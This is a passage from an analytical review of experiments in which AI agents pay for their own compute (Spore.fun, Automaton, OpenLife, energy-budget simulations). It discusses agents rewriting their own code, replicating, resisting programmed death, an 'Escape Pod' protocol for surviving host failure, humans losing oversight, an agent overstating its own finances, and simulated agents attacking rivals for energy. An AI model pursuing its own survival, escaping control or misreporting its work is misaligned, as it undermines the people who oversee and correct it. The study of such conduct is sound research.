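The money kept an agent's process and memory going, but it did not help maintain the shared language model. It did not sustain a growing lineage either, because the founder outlived all its descendants. The token has been the most durable part. SPORE still has more than 18,000 holders, and it will stay on the blockchain even if the agent never posts again.

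Sealed hardware could make an agent's death more final than that of ordinary software. If the only copy of its key and memories is inside the sealed environment, nobody can restore it, and any money in its wallet is lost. But if a key-management system can release the same secrets to a new machine, the agent can start again. How precarious the agent is therefore depends on a design choice that outsiders may not know about.

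Under the valuation rule, an agent can also die when nothing about it has decayed or run out. An agent whose token was worth $400,000 at the deadline would have to shut down even if it had enough money for years of computing. The designers imposed that risk, as Suzuki did with a "metabolic" charge.

If survival was a goal for the agents themselves, they might have tried to avoid their programmed death, for example by moving their money or asking their followers for help. None of the five unexpected patterns that Hu and Rong report involves such an attempt. They attribute the agents' drive to survive to the life cycle that the developers designed, which includes self-destruction.

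## Automaton: an agent that stops when it cannot pay

In Automaton, an open-source agent program by the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen, an agent runs until it can no longer pay for its computing. This rule is simpler than Spore.fun's, under which agents had to shut down if their tokens missed a target valuation, even if they still had money. Wen announced Automaton on X on 17 February 2026 as "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", CryptoRank reported. He also said on his website that the first automaton was already earning, according to Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*.

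Few of Automaton's parts were new. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) points out that agents already had wallets, x402 payments and timers that wake them at intervals. Wen combined these and required the agent to earn enough to keep running. He also set up Conway Cloud, which sells servers and inference to agents for stablecoins.

### How an automaton works

A person has to start the first automaton. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own code and documentation, the installer creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway Cloud, so the agent needs no email address or password. The installer also asks for the agent's name, its creator's address and a genesis prompt, the agent's first instruction. A separate command lets the creator add money.

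From then on, a language model runs in a loop. On each turn it receives the agent's identity, balance, survival tier and conversation history, decides what to do, uses a tool and reads the result. It can run any command on a Linux server, put a website online, register a domain name, buy inference and make payments. A background timer called the heartbeat checks the agent's health and balance even while the loop sleeps.

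The agent also writes and revises a file about itself, SOUL.md. It can edit its own source code while running, install new tools and change the heartbeat's schedule. The program logs all edits, limits how often the agent can make them and blocks changes to a few protected files.

A successful automaton can start a child by renting a server, putting money in the child's wallet and writing its genesis prompt. EternalSeedBox has a formula for when a parent can afford this. Conway Research gives none, so the decision seems to be left to the model.

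The protected files include a "constitution" of three laws, which every child inherits. The first forbids harming people, including by deception or theft, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second tells the agent to earn its existence through honest work and to accept death rather than break the first law. The third forbids it to misrepresent itself but lets it guard its strategy against manipulation by strangers, though its creator may inspect everything.

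### Survival tiers

The agent's balance determines which of four tiers it is in. Conway Research specifies an amount only for the last tier, which applies when the balance is zero. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an agent on Conway Cloud that calls itself Fortune Cat (account name Tiphis) reports that it enters low-compute mode below $1 and sends distress signals below 10 cents. The 10-cent threshold probably corresponds to the critical tier.

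| Tier | Balance | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $1 or more | The agent uses the best models and a fast heartbeat |
| Low compute | Below $1 | It switches to a cheaper model, slows its heartbeat and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Below 10 cents | It uses as little inference as possible and looks for any income |
| Dead | Zero | It stops |

Other automatons may use different amounts, since they can edit their own code.

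These thresholds are very low, and they are set in money rather than time. An EternalSeedBox node tops up its lease when less than 30 days remain, whereas an automaton's last dollar might pay for a day or an hour, depending on what it is doing.

Switching to a smaller model can still make a large difference. Fortune Cat puts the saving at about 90 per cent. Leaving aside server costs, an agent that spends $10 a day on inference and earns $6 loses $4 a day, so its last dollar would last six hours. With a model that costs $1 a day, the same dollar would last 24 hours without any income, and the agent would break even if it earned $1 a day, a sixth of its previous income. It is uncertain whether it could earn that much with a weaker model.

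This resembles the way an animal slows its metabolism when food is scarce. The agent is adaptive in Di Paolo's sense and, unlike an EternalSeedBox node, can look for new customers.

The critical tier is risky because the agent is supposed to be "seeking any path to revenue" when it can least afford the inference to judge whether a path is honest. COAI Research's *Position* argues that the laws are weak protection here because terms such as "harm" and "genuine value" need interpretation, and an agent short of money has a reason to interpret them in its own favour. The agent can also rewrite most of the program that protects the constitution. COAI Research reports no tests of automatons and thinks current ones probably can't do serious harm, so this criticism of the design isn't evidence of misconduct.

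### How many ran and what they earned

Nobody appears to have published a reliable record of what automatons have earned or how long they have lasted. Most available figures come from Wen or Fortune Cat, and both have an interest in promoting the project.

According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said in an interview two days after the announcement that thousands of automatons were checking the code repository for updates. AI Explorer's *Automaton* says that more than 18,000 were registered within a few days but gives no source. Automatons register when they are set up, so neither number measures how many ever sold anything.

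Wen was vague about revenue. He said that agents with profitable methods, such as on prediction markets, kept quiet about them, as human traders do. That could explain why nobody describes the methods, but not the lack of a total. Automatons register their identities on Base, the public blockchain where Ling and colleagues traced x402 payments, so someone could try to add up the agents' receipts, though this would require separating customers' payments from money that creators put in.

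Wen said that he loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limits of his personal credit cards. If there really were 18,000 agents, $1,000 would come to less than six cents each, which is below Fortune Cat's threshold for distress signals.

Wen gave no figure for any payments from the agents to Conway, and rapid use of credits shows demand for free or prepaid computing, not income. The agents may still have been paying for their servers while Wen only bought capacity in advance, as a growing business might.

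Fortune Cat's post gives the most detail about a single automaton. It reports that the automaton had run for more than 230 hours, or just under ten days, and had a balance of $7.61. The automaton had completed about 160 turns, roughly one every hour and a half. It usually used MiniMax M2.5, which costs a dollar an hour to run continuously, according to the model's developer. At that rate, the balance would pay for less than eight hours of continuous use.

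The post lists "Revenue Models That Actually Work", with tips for technical articles as the main one, but gives no earnings for any of them. It omits how much money Fortune Cat started with, so the $7.61 could be profit or what remained of a gift. The post ends with a wallet address and a request for tips. Its claim that the agent wrote it is hard to verify.

Fortune Cat also reports 371 child agents, none of which is still running. They were workers with tasks of at most four hours, and some stopped because of network faults or lack of money. They seem to have been more like temporary staff than offspring that might have continued a lineage.

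Similar agents on other platforms give some idea of the sums involved. build or die's *paid-apijj* describes an agent that ran on a deposit and had less than a day's money left after six work cycles. Another agent, Pip, found a paying customer after it emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, in September 2026 to ask for freelance work. Shevlin's X post about the email got more than a million views. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes seeing the post and hiring Pip.

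At the $15 a day assumed in earlier examples, $8 would pay for about half a day. Pip's own email led indirectly to the sale, which is better evidence of earning than a token that rises with the market. But part of the attraction was the novelty of an AI agent asking for work, which would wear off if thousands did it.

### What an automaton depends on

An automaton has no model of its own. Conway Cloud offers Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5, which come from four companies. Any of these companies could raise its prices, withdraw a model or refuse to serve agents of this kind. The agent could then switch to another model, but if it could not buy inference from anyone, it would be unable to work out what to do next, however much money it had.

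Kimi K2.5 has open weights, but running it independently would take far more than the "$5 server" in Conway's introduction. Christopher considers running models locally unrealistic even for most hobbyists who run agents.

An automaton also depends on Conway. It needs no account with Anthropic or OpenAI, presumably because Conway has one and resells the inference. Wen wanted software to be able to act without human permission, but agents on Conway Cloud still need the permission of one intermediary instead of several suppliers. In the first week, their supply of servers depended partly on one man's credit limit.

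People also maintain the software. Conway Research warns that some things may break and invites outside programmers to fix them. Automatons check for new versions and decide for themselves whether to install them, according to Wen, whereas EternalSeedBox nodes install any new version they find.

The agent's goals come from people too. Wen's constitution ranks above everything else, and the first automaton in a lineage gets its purpose from its creator's genesis prompt. A child gets its prompt from its parent, so later generations could drift from what the first creator wanted, though they still inherit the three laws.

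### Buterin's objections

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen on X on 19 February. His main objection, quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, was that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world. If an AI system acts for weeks without a person checking its work, it can do a great deal that nobody wanted before anyone notices and corrects it. Buterin thinks that today this produces "slop", or low-quality content, instead of solving people's problems. With much more powerful AI, he fears irreversible harm to humanity.

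A defender of Automaton could answer that customers provide feedback, since an agent that makes nothing people want runs out of money. COAI Research replies that this argument works only while people are the customers. Agents that sold mainly to other agents could prosper without benefiting people. Even with human customers, sales are crude feedback, because they show that someone paid but not whether the agent misled the buyer or harmed someone else.

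Buterin's second objection is that Wen calls automatons "sovereign" even though the models behind them belong to highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) compares such an agent to a recluse who claims to be self-sufficient at home while a property manager controls the electricity, internet and hot water.

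This undermines the claim of sovereignty more than the claim of self-maintenance. Hu and Rong define a sovereign agent as one that no single party can shut down, and an agent on Conway Cloud would fail that test if Conway stopped serving it. But a self-maintaining agent, like a rabbit, can depend on supplies that others could cut off, as long as it obtains them through its own activity.

Wen does not seem to have answered Buterin directly. He came closest in the TBPN interview, when he argued that people should build autonomous agents in the open, where others can watch them develop, because otherwise someone will build them in secret. Openness helps people find faults in the published program, but it does less to shorten the feedback distance, because each agent can rewrite its own copy and, as Wen said, the successful ones do not reveal how they make money. His argument also does not address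 the dependence on centralised models.

Others defended the project as an experiment. Christopher cites the software executive Nader Dabit, who argued that crypto has often advanced because people built strange things before anyone understood their value. Christopher agrees that there should be more such experiments but would prefer them in controlled settings. A controlled trial could also record the deposits, sales and costs that are missing from the public evidence.

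### What the agent's income would preserve

An automaton is meant to earn its own money and buy its own supplies, the arrangement covered by the first of the four questions. To show that one had done so, its operator would need to publish the automaton's starting balance, any later gifts, customer payments and full running costs over several months.

An automaton switches between hosted models, so its weights are not what persists. Its income pays for a running process and for a server that may hold its memory, its edited code and SOUL.md. Conway Research instead identifies the agent with its wallet. The wallet's key is one of the few things about an automaton that need not change. But an agent that was only its key would hardly need an income, because storing the key costs almost nothing and the key would still work after the automaton had stopped.

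The stop at zero is a rule in the program, and Conway Research mentions no deletion of files. Someone who followed the basic installation instructions could have all the agent's files on their own computer, add $5 and presumably start it again. An agent on a rented server could lose more, depending on what the host does with the disk when payments stop. (Whether a programmed death can make an agent precarious is a question for the theory.)

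Christopher says Automaton is designed to survive rather than to complete a task. The tiers support this reading because they change what the agent does whenever its balance falls, whatever task its creator assigned. But the agent is also instructed, under the second law, to earn its existence, so if it looks for work, it might be following that instruction. Even if it kept running when shutting down was the best way to finish its job, that would not settle whether survival is the agent's own goal, because the second law could explain that behavior too.

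## OpenLife: six agents asked to earn their running costs

In March 2026, researchers in Japan began OpenLife, an experiment whose finances are better documented than Automaton's. They gave each of six language-model agents $600, let them operate freely on the internet and logged what they did. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) covers roughly the first twelve weeks. One of the agents, which calls itself sami, also blogs about its finances.

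Three of the OpenLife researchers had earlier built the self-employed smart contract. OpenLife aimed to study self-maintenance, in the sense used by Di Paolo, Moreno and Mossio, and to test whether agents could maintain themselves among real people, companies and websites instead of in a simulated world.

### Notes for the next session

OpenLife extends OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. A timer starts each session, the scaffold gives the model a set of text files, and the model works until the session ends. Sessions last 30 to 90 minutes, according to sami's *Why I Submitted a Paper to a Conference* (2026). The model keeps nothing between sessions, so any continuity the agent has must come from what it has written down.

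Most of this is stored in a memory graph. Each node is a short statement about an event, a fact, a method or the agent itself, and each link records how two statements relate, for example that one caused the other. OpenLife uses a language model to judge from the meaning of the statements whether they are related, how, and how strongly, whereas many such systems strengthen a link when two items keep occurring together. The model can connect a submission with its later rejection even if the two entries have few words in common. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's graph had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links. A model labelled one cluster of nodes "Monetization Dead Ends".

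The graph also makes remembering cheaper, because the model has less text to process. In a test with 12 questions about sami's past, searching the graph used 721 tokens (fragments of words) per question, while giving the model an index of the whole memory used 20,226. The index gave more complete answers. The graph's answers scored slightly higher for relevance, though that could be chance with so few questions.

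Background processes condense the graph into a few short files, including a policy on how to act and descriptions of who the agent is. The agent can rewrite these files, and the scaffold loads them at the start of the next session. In sami's *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (2026), the agent calls its handoff note "a letter I wrote to a stranger who happens to share my name".

Masumori and colleagues call this a limited self-reconstructive loop. It is the part of OpenLife that most resembles a cell making its own membrane. But the agent remakes only its text, not the machines that store it.

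The agents have no fixed task, so they have no score to maximise. Instead, a model comments in words on their recent actions and outcomes. Another process changes the policy file if the same lesson recurs over several episodes. The researchers leave it to later work to measure how well this kind of learning performs.

Every model call reduces the agent's budget, and the design treats an agent with an empty budget as dead. Masumori and colleagues compare this to a metabolism. The design is meant to give the agent a stake in what it does, since how much it spends and earns affects how long it survives.

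### From $600 to a daily allowance

The agents sami and uro used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent called me used GPT-5.4, and nyx used Gemma 4 on a local machine. A seventh agent, kei, changed the code under human oversight and did not have to survive. People also opened accounts, repaired failures and built things the agents asked for, but they did not direct the agents' daily activity.

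The first agent, sami, started on 27 March. In *$600 to Live* (2026), sami writes that its $600 was meant to last 30 days and that its instructions were simply to live freely. It had about a month to find an income of $20 a day.

The agent almost wasted its budget before it had tried to earn any money. A timer woke it every five minutes, and each waking cost a few cents even when there was nothing to do. In *Week 1* (2026), sami puts the cost of merely existing at 85 per cent of its budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. The agent then named itself after a Japanese word for waking and rewrote its identity file as a greeting to the next self to wake up.

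None of the six earned enough to keep going before the $600 ran out. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day, which they call a basic income.

Under the allowance, an agent that ran out of money stopped for only a few hours. In *What $15 a Day Buys You*, sami explains that if it overspends, it stops until the budget resets at 7 a.m. Tokyo time. Its files are still there when it restarts. At the start, sami had expected to be shut down at zero, "possibly forever", but the researchers chose to keep the agents running. The experiment therefore never tested whether such a shutdown would have been permanent.

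It also stopped being a test of whether the agents could earn their survival, because they received the $15 however little they earned. The researchers kept all six going, and none supported itself. An incorrect version of the story circulated in August. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a claim from X that five agents ran out of money and shut down while sami supported itself.

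The agents designed an "Escape Pod" protocol to let an agent continue after its host machine fails. The group first agrees that the machine has failed, and an encrypted copy of the agent may then move to another one. The protocol is unfinished, but if it worked, the agents would be less precarious.

### A $5 sale and two sets of accounts

Around day 79, sami collected 20 of its essays into a $5 book, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy. At $15 a day, the $5 would cover eight hours of running costs. Masumori and colleagues describe the sale as the first income any of the agents earned outside tasks the researchers had assigned.

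The agent's own figures are different. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, sami says that it had a budget of $30 a day and had earned $50 in week two by building a bot for a client. The spending total does not fit the terms in the researchers' paper, which are $600 at the start and $15 a day from 9 May. An earlier post by sami gives a third figure. The comparison below takes 11 June as day 80, as sami does:

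| Date of post | Spending according to sami | Money available under the paper's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Day 58 | $870 (58 days at $15) | $780 |
| Day 79 | $2,370 (79 days at $30) | $1,095 |

Each of sami's totals multiplies the daily rate it gave at the time by its age in days. The allowance may have doubled between the two posts, but even if it doubled the day after the first, the total by day 79 would have been only $1,410. An agent that starts each session from notes could easily miss that the rate had changed. The researchers kept budget logs, so the terms they report are probably more reliable.

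The $50 is harder to explain. If the researchers arranged the job, the payment would not count as income outside an assigned task, and the two accounts would be consistent. Neither account identifies the client. In *Day 6*, sami reports that it had become a founding member of Their Inc., where Masumori also has a position, so the client could have been someone connected with the project. In that case, the payment was a subsidy. Counting the $50 and the $5, sami had earned about 5 per cent of its running costs by mid-June.

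Sales remained slow at first. On day 99, sami's *170 Essays, 1 Sale* reported that sami still had only one buyer, who had read 88 of its essays in order. By 12 August, sami had made eleven sales across four volumes, worth $55 since June, according to its *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*. That is about 92 cents a day over the two months, and replacing a $15 daily allowance would have taken three sales a day.

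There were even fewer customers, because one reader bought three volumes over three months (sami, *What It's Like When the Third One Sells*) and others bought whole sets. It is also unclear how much of the money could have paid for inference, since sami's *What the System Is* recorded at one point that payouts were paused.

The agent sami wrote the essays, but Masumori set up the files, payment processing and storefront for the fourth volume because sami could not do so from inside a session.

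### Why the agents could not earn a living

Masumori and colleagues blame both the internet and the agents. The agents met the obstacles that Qu and colleagues had listed, along with demands for a phone number and unreliable logins. Companies accept agents as tools that people use, but often shut them out when they act for themselves. The agent sami tried several ways of making money:

| Where sami looked for income | What happened |
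|---|---|
| GitHub bounties, which pay programmers for fixing open-source software | It submitted four pieces of work worth up to $375, then the project's page disappeared |
| NEAR Agent Market, where agents bid for jobs | It lost every bid |
| ClawGig, a site for hiring agents | No jobs came |
| dev.to, a site for programmers' articles | The site banned it after about 30 days |
| Zenn, a Japanese technology site | The site suspended its account |
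| Qiita, another technology site | Limits on posting made the site impractical |

The bounty figures come from sami's *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (2026) and the rest from its 79-day account.

Prejudice against software does not fully explain the bans. In *35 Views, 0 Dollars, 12 Articles*, sami reported that it had published 17 articles by its fourth day and attracted 35 views. A site trying to keep out spam would have good reason to object to a new author with that record, human or not. At one point people dismissed the agents' posts as "slop".

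Other agents report similar results, though nobody has audited them. Aurora (2026) tried 14 platforms in its first four days and found three that worked. It earned nothing and used an estimated $150 or more of inference. In *Day 4 P&L*, Colony-0 reports earning five cents in 84 hours and being blocked by 12 platforms. Olivia (2026), in *I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks, 2 sales, $54*, reports selling two copies of a $27 pack of programming instructions. Both buyers found the pack through an article that led to a public sample of the work.

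Agents can also spoil a market for one another. *I'm an AI with $25 and a Mission*, from Elif's Newsletter, describes an agent that submitted work for bounties worth $800. The project then closed every submission and ended its bounty programme, apparently because AI-generated entries had overwhelmed it. The agent reported that its own code was fully tested, but the organisers had no easy way to distinguish it from the other entries.

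The agents themselves were weak at deciding what to do. Masumori and colleagues found that a model that is competent at solving the problems people give it is much worse at finding problems whose solutions would help it survive. Tests that supply the projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, don't measure this second ability.

In its post about the 170 essays, sami admits that "staying alive" had come to mean continuing to write, and that it had neglected whatever might make the writing earn money. It had tracked visits to its links and added requests to buy, but sales stayed at one.

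In response to failure, the agents moved from mass posting to work that only they could produce, and from broadcasting to building relationships. This change was adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, but it did not bring in enough money to affect whether they survived.

Masumori and colleagues suggest adding an upper layer that sets goals and gives the model concrete tasks, which it handles well. Better models might also choose more useful work. Neither change would give an agent a phone number or a bank account. A person can lend it theirs, as Masumori did with the storefront, but the agent then depends on that person to keep its business open.

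### More spontaneous and more distinct

The researchers also looked for signs that the agents were becoming more independent. They examined about 10,500 messages on Discord, the chat service they shared with the agents. They classed a message as a reaction if anyone had written in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. At first, almost all the messages were reactions. The spontaneous share rose steeply from late April and stayed high after the allowance began.

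In late April, however, the researchers had changed the agents' instructions. OpenClaw's standard text presents the agent as a personal assistant, discourages self-preservation and has it stay quiet when it has nothing to do. The new text described the agents as artificial life and dropped both the discouragement and the instruction to stay quiet. Without that instruction, an agent will naturally start more conversations. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that the new text plausibly caused much of the change in behaviour and that they cannot separate its effect from anything that emerged by itself.

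The spontaneous share could also stay high even if the agents had become no more inclined to start things, because the total number of messages fell after 9 May, and in a quieter channel fewer messages come within 15 minutes of another. Since a timer also wakes the agents, a "spontaneous" message is just one that no recent message prompted.

To test whether the agents were becoming more distinct, the researchers collected the text each agent produced when nobody had written to it and converted each text into a list of numbers representing its content. They used these to calculate a silhouette score, which compares how close an agent's texts are to one another with how close they are to the nearest other agent's. The score is near zero when the agents' texts overlap and approaches 1 when they form separate clusters. It rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well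 above where it had started. In Discord conversation, it stayed near zero because the agents adopted a common style there.

This is better evidence than the message counts, since the researchers corrected for the falling volume of text. But it measures what the agents wrote about, and Masumori and colleagues caution that it does not show a stable personality. The agent uro has composed more than a thousand pieces of music while sami writes essays, so their texts would differ for that reason alone. Each agent also rereads its own notes, so it is likely to return to subjects it has recently written about. Two copies of an ordinary chatbot that kept separate notes might diverge in the same way.

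The agents have since answered questions about themselves, and a workshop at the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted a paper with all six as authors. *What It's Like to Be Told Good News* (sami, 2026) gives two of the paper's results. On a seven-point scale, the agents' reported desire to persist was 6.8 and their reported fear of forced sleep was 2.5. The low fear would make sense for agents that wake up with their files intact. But a language model that has read that it is artificial life in an experiment about survival will probably say it wants to survive. The reviewers asked the authors to limit their claims to OpenLife.

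### Neither closure nor autopoiesis

Masumori and colleagues claim that researchers can now build such agents and study them in the open world, but do not say that they have created artificial life. They describe parts of the design as steps towards operational closure, in which a system's processes depend on and sustain one another, but write that they "claim neither closure nor autopoiesis".

That restraint fits the evidence. The agents maintain their memories and self-descriptions, and reading these shapes what they do next, which forms a kind of loop. But the loop runs on inference that the researchers pay for, and the agents' work earns almost nothing to replace that money. In its 79-day account, sami writes that the chain that keeps it running "has a break in it".

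It is equally unclear whether survival was the agents' own goal or the researchers'. The researchers designed the agents to keep themselves running, so their efforts to do so were what the design called for. The agents had no other task, and so never faced one that they could have best completed by shutting down. Once the allowance had made earning unnecessary, the music, games and websites they made were no longer evidence of how much weight they gave to survival.

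### Can dependence support alignment?

The agents' failure to support themselves may have had an advantage, since depending on others might make their behavior more stable. Alignment usually means making AI systems act as people intend, but Masumori and colleagues propose thinking of it as compatibility between the conditions that different parties need to persist. An OpenLife agent needs its budget, its accounts, human oversight and the recognition of other agents, so it would endanger itself if it harmed the people who provide these things.

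In support, they report that the agents have not tried to seize resources, escalate harmfully or escape containment. They say this doesn't guarantee safety, because people monitored the agents and could halt any of them. The allowance also removed the pressure most likely to provoke bad behaviour. In an earlier simulation by two of the same researchers, some agents short of resources attacked their competitors. Dependence also doesn't prevent harm through carelessness. For example, liv accepted a key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email.

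*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a related argument that morality between humans and AI can rest on mutually beneficial cooperation under conditions of physical dependency. In OpenLife, the dependency was lopsided because the agents could not have continued without the researchers, who gained a subject to study but could have stopped paying at any time.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model mathematically when dependence would favour helpful behaviour. They compare AI systems that spend some of their resources on helping people with systems that spend everything on replicating themselves. Helping is a disadvantage in normal times, and if its benefits reach everyone, unhelpful lineages gain from them too. But copies of one system share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable many of them. If people then restore the helpful ones first,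 helping acts as insurance against such failures.

An invented example illustrates how the insurance can make up for slower growth. Suppose a selfish lineage doubles in a normal period and a helpful one grows by half. In one period out of ten, a shared fault strikes, and people restore the helpful lineage to half its former size but leave the selfish one at 1 per cent. Growth multiplies across periods, so rare disasters greatly reduce a lineage's long-run size. In the long run, the helpful lineage grows by about 34 per cent per period and the selfish one by about 18 per cent. If the selfish lineage also recovered to half its size, whether people restored it or it restored itself, it would grow by 74 per cent per period and easily outgrow the helpful one.

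Dependence therefore favours helpfulness only if people can tell which systems have helped them, and only while the systems cannot recover alone. Lo and Zhao find that both conditions can weaken. AI lineages may invest in their own recovery, or become so numerous that human help is spread too thin. Checking how systems behave takes effort but benefits everyone, so people may leave it to others. Severe penalties cannot reliably replace checking, because when people judge imperfectly, penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply.

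The model concerns competing lineages over many generations, so it cannot explain what six agents without offspring did in twelve weeks. To test the idea, OpenLife would have to make support depend on how an agent behaves. The $15 a day did not depend on behavior, so it gave good conduct no advantage. The researchers could halt a particular agent, which was closer to what the model requires, but they report no case of doing so for misconduct.

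An agent that earned its running costs would no longer need a sponsor, but it would still need customers. Customers could reward good conduct only if they could see it, and someone who buys a book of essays learns very little about what else the agent did to stay in business.

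## Experiments that give language models an energy budget

In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues gave their agents real money, but removed most of the danger by paying them an allowance. A simulation can keep the danger. The researcher invents a currency, usually called energy, deducts some whenever a language model acts, and stops the model when its balance reaches zero. Because the currency is artificial, the researcher can change how much energy an action uses, or what happens at zero, without changing anything else. Some hope that this will do more than alter a model's behaviour. *AGI Needs Hunger*, for example, holds that real agency requires an "artificial hunger".

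### The budget rule

Most of these experiments use some version of the same rule. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, apply it once a day to each agent. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*E*(next) = max(0, *E* − *cq* − *b* + *W* + *T*(in) − *T*(out))

Here *E* is the agent's energy, *q* is the number of model calls it made that day, *c* is the energy deducted per call, and *b* is the energy deducted each day. *W* is the energy it earned by solving tasks it was assigned, and *T*(in) and *T*(out) are the energy it received from other agents and sent to them. An agent whose energy reaches zero can no longer take part.

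Zhang and Shang put six agents in each simulated world, using GPT and DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 per call. Three cybersecurity puzzles were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an automatic checker decided whether a solution was correct.

Suppose an agent is down to 8 units and makes 25 calls a day, which cost it 2 units on top of the daily 3:

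1. On the first day it finds no work, so it ends with 8 − 5 = 3.
2. On the second day another agent sends it 4 units, and it ends with 3 − 5 + 4 = 2.
3. On the third day it fails a puzzle. The sum is 2 − 5 = −3, which the rule turns into zero, and the agent is out. If it had solved the cheapest puzzle, it would have had 11.

In the 12 main worlds, agents averaged about 23 calls a day. At that rate, an agent without income runs out of units on its eighth day. Together the agents earned 944 units, about a quarter of what they spent, so they relied mainly on the units they started with.

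Zhang and Shang also ran groups of four worlds in which they changed one feature at a time. In one group, they deleted the instruction to survive but still removed agents whose energy reached zero. All the agents still ran out of energy, and they rescued one another about as often as before. A rescue is a transfer that lets the recipient cover its next daily charge and carry on. In another group, agents could see and send energy, but nothing happened to them when it reached zero. They made 1 transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, and no rescues, compared with 12. They still competed over who would hand out the puzzles.

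So the consequence of running out mattered more than the word "survive". But 39 of the 40 missing transfers came from the two worlds with GPT models, since the DeepSeek agents had hardly sent any in the first place. The drop is also unsurprising, because the agents no longer needed rescuing.

### A model that reads its own energy level

A more ambitious claim comes from Li, in *Metabolic Self-Organization*, an experiment from May 2026 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Generating text used up a finite energy budget, and Li fed the current level back to the model as part of its input. Li calls this interoceptive feedback, after the senses that register the state of the body, such as hunger. The main measure was how many steps the model lasted:

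| Condition | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| No feedback | About 20 |
| Feedback | More than 31 |
| Feedback removed | Collapse within 13 |
| Disturbance that drifts gradually | 20.5 |
| Disturbance that jumps at random | 8.6 |

The last two rows come from a test of whether the pattern of a disturbance matters more than its size. One row uses a drifting disturbance, in which each value resembles the one before, and the other uses a disturbance whose values are independent. *Metabolic Self-Organization* reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹ for the difference between the two, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

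Li concludes that a "functional self-boundary" emerged spontaneously and that vulnerability can produce agency. The feedback clearly helped. If nothing replenished the budget, lasting 31 steps instead of 20 means that the average step used about 35 per cent less energy.

But models also economise when nobody presents the budget as a matter of survival. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents built simulation models under a limit on the number of tokens they could generate. A plain notice about the budget cut the runs that hit the limit from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents are told after each step how many tokens they have left, only so that they can plan.

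Another of Li's results counts against the idea that the model was looking after itself. Without feedback, Li's measure of free energy varied with the energy level, with a slope of 0.0043. With feedback, the slope was 0.0004, about a tenth as steep, so the model was about as frugal with plenty of energy as with little. Li describes this as constant frugality. Di Paolo's adaptivity, however, requires a system to notice that it is nearing its limits and change course. The slope would be just as shallow if any mention of a budget made the model brief. One could test this by feeding the model false readings that always showed a full budget. If it stayed just as frugal, it would be responding to the reminder and not to its energy level.

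### Whether Li's "free energy" is the theory's quantity

Li connects the experiment to the free energy principle by measuring energy use with a "variational free energy proxy". But Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*, distinguish variational free energy, which is a statistical quantity, from the electrical or chemical energy that a system uses. A system can use a lot of electrical or chemical energy while its variational free energy is low.

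The theory's quantity depends on a belief about the hidden causes of observations. A language model computes something simpler, the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. These probabilities make it easy to calculate how surprising a token is or how uncertain the model is about the next one.

Such a proxy would resemble free energy in form. Li reports that it could not be reduced below about 3.2 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. If that is the model's average uncertainty per token, it is equivalent to choosing among about 25 equally likely tokens.

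The resemblance stops there, because the surprise would concern the model's own output. In the theory, surprise concerns what the world does to the system, which is why low surprise is related to staying alive. A model that repeated one word forever would have highly predictable output, but the repetition itself wouldn't keep a computer running. It would help the model survive only because the experimenter had made predictable text use less of the energy budget. Li's quantity is therefore best read as a stand-in, and a fall in it is not evidence of self-evidencing.

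The claim about a self-boundary has a similar problem. Survival times are not evidence of a Markov blanket, because they do not measure how the model's internal states relate to the world beyond its inputs and outputs. An easier test would be to show the model two energy levels, its own and another model's, and see whether it conserved energy only when its own was low. Currently, the program around the model tracks its energy, and there is as much reason to attribute a boundary to a thermostat that cuts its own power use after reading a meter.

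Li also describes the resulting agency as grounded in thermodynamic reality, but Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, gives a reason to doubt this. Every irreversible operation on a bit requires a minimum amount of energy, including the operations that run a language model. But the hardware neither rewards a model for being right nor penalises it for making things up. Li's budget adds a penalty in software, and the electricity would keep flowing if the count reached zero.

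### Attacks over food in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a world where they could compete for energy. It is based on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a food source supplies 50. Agents can also talk, share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. All eight models tested are old by now, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest.

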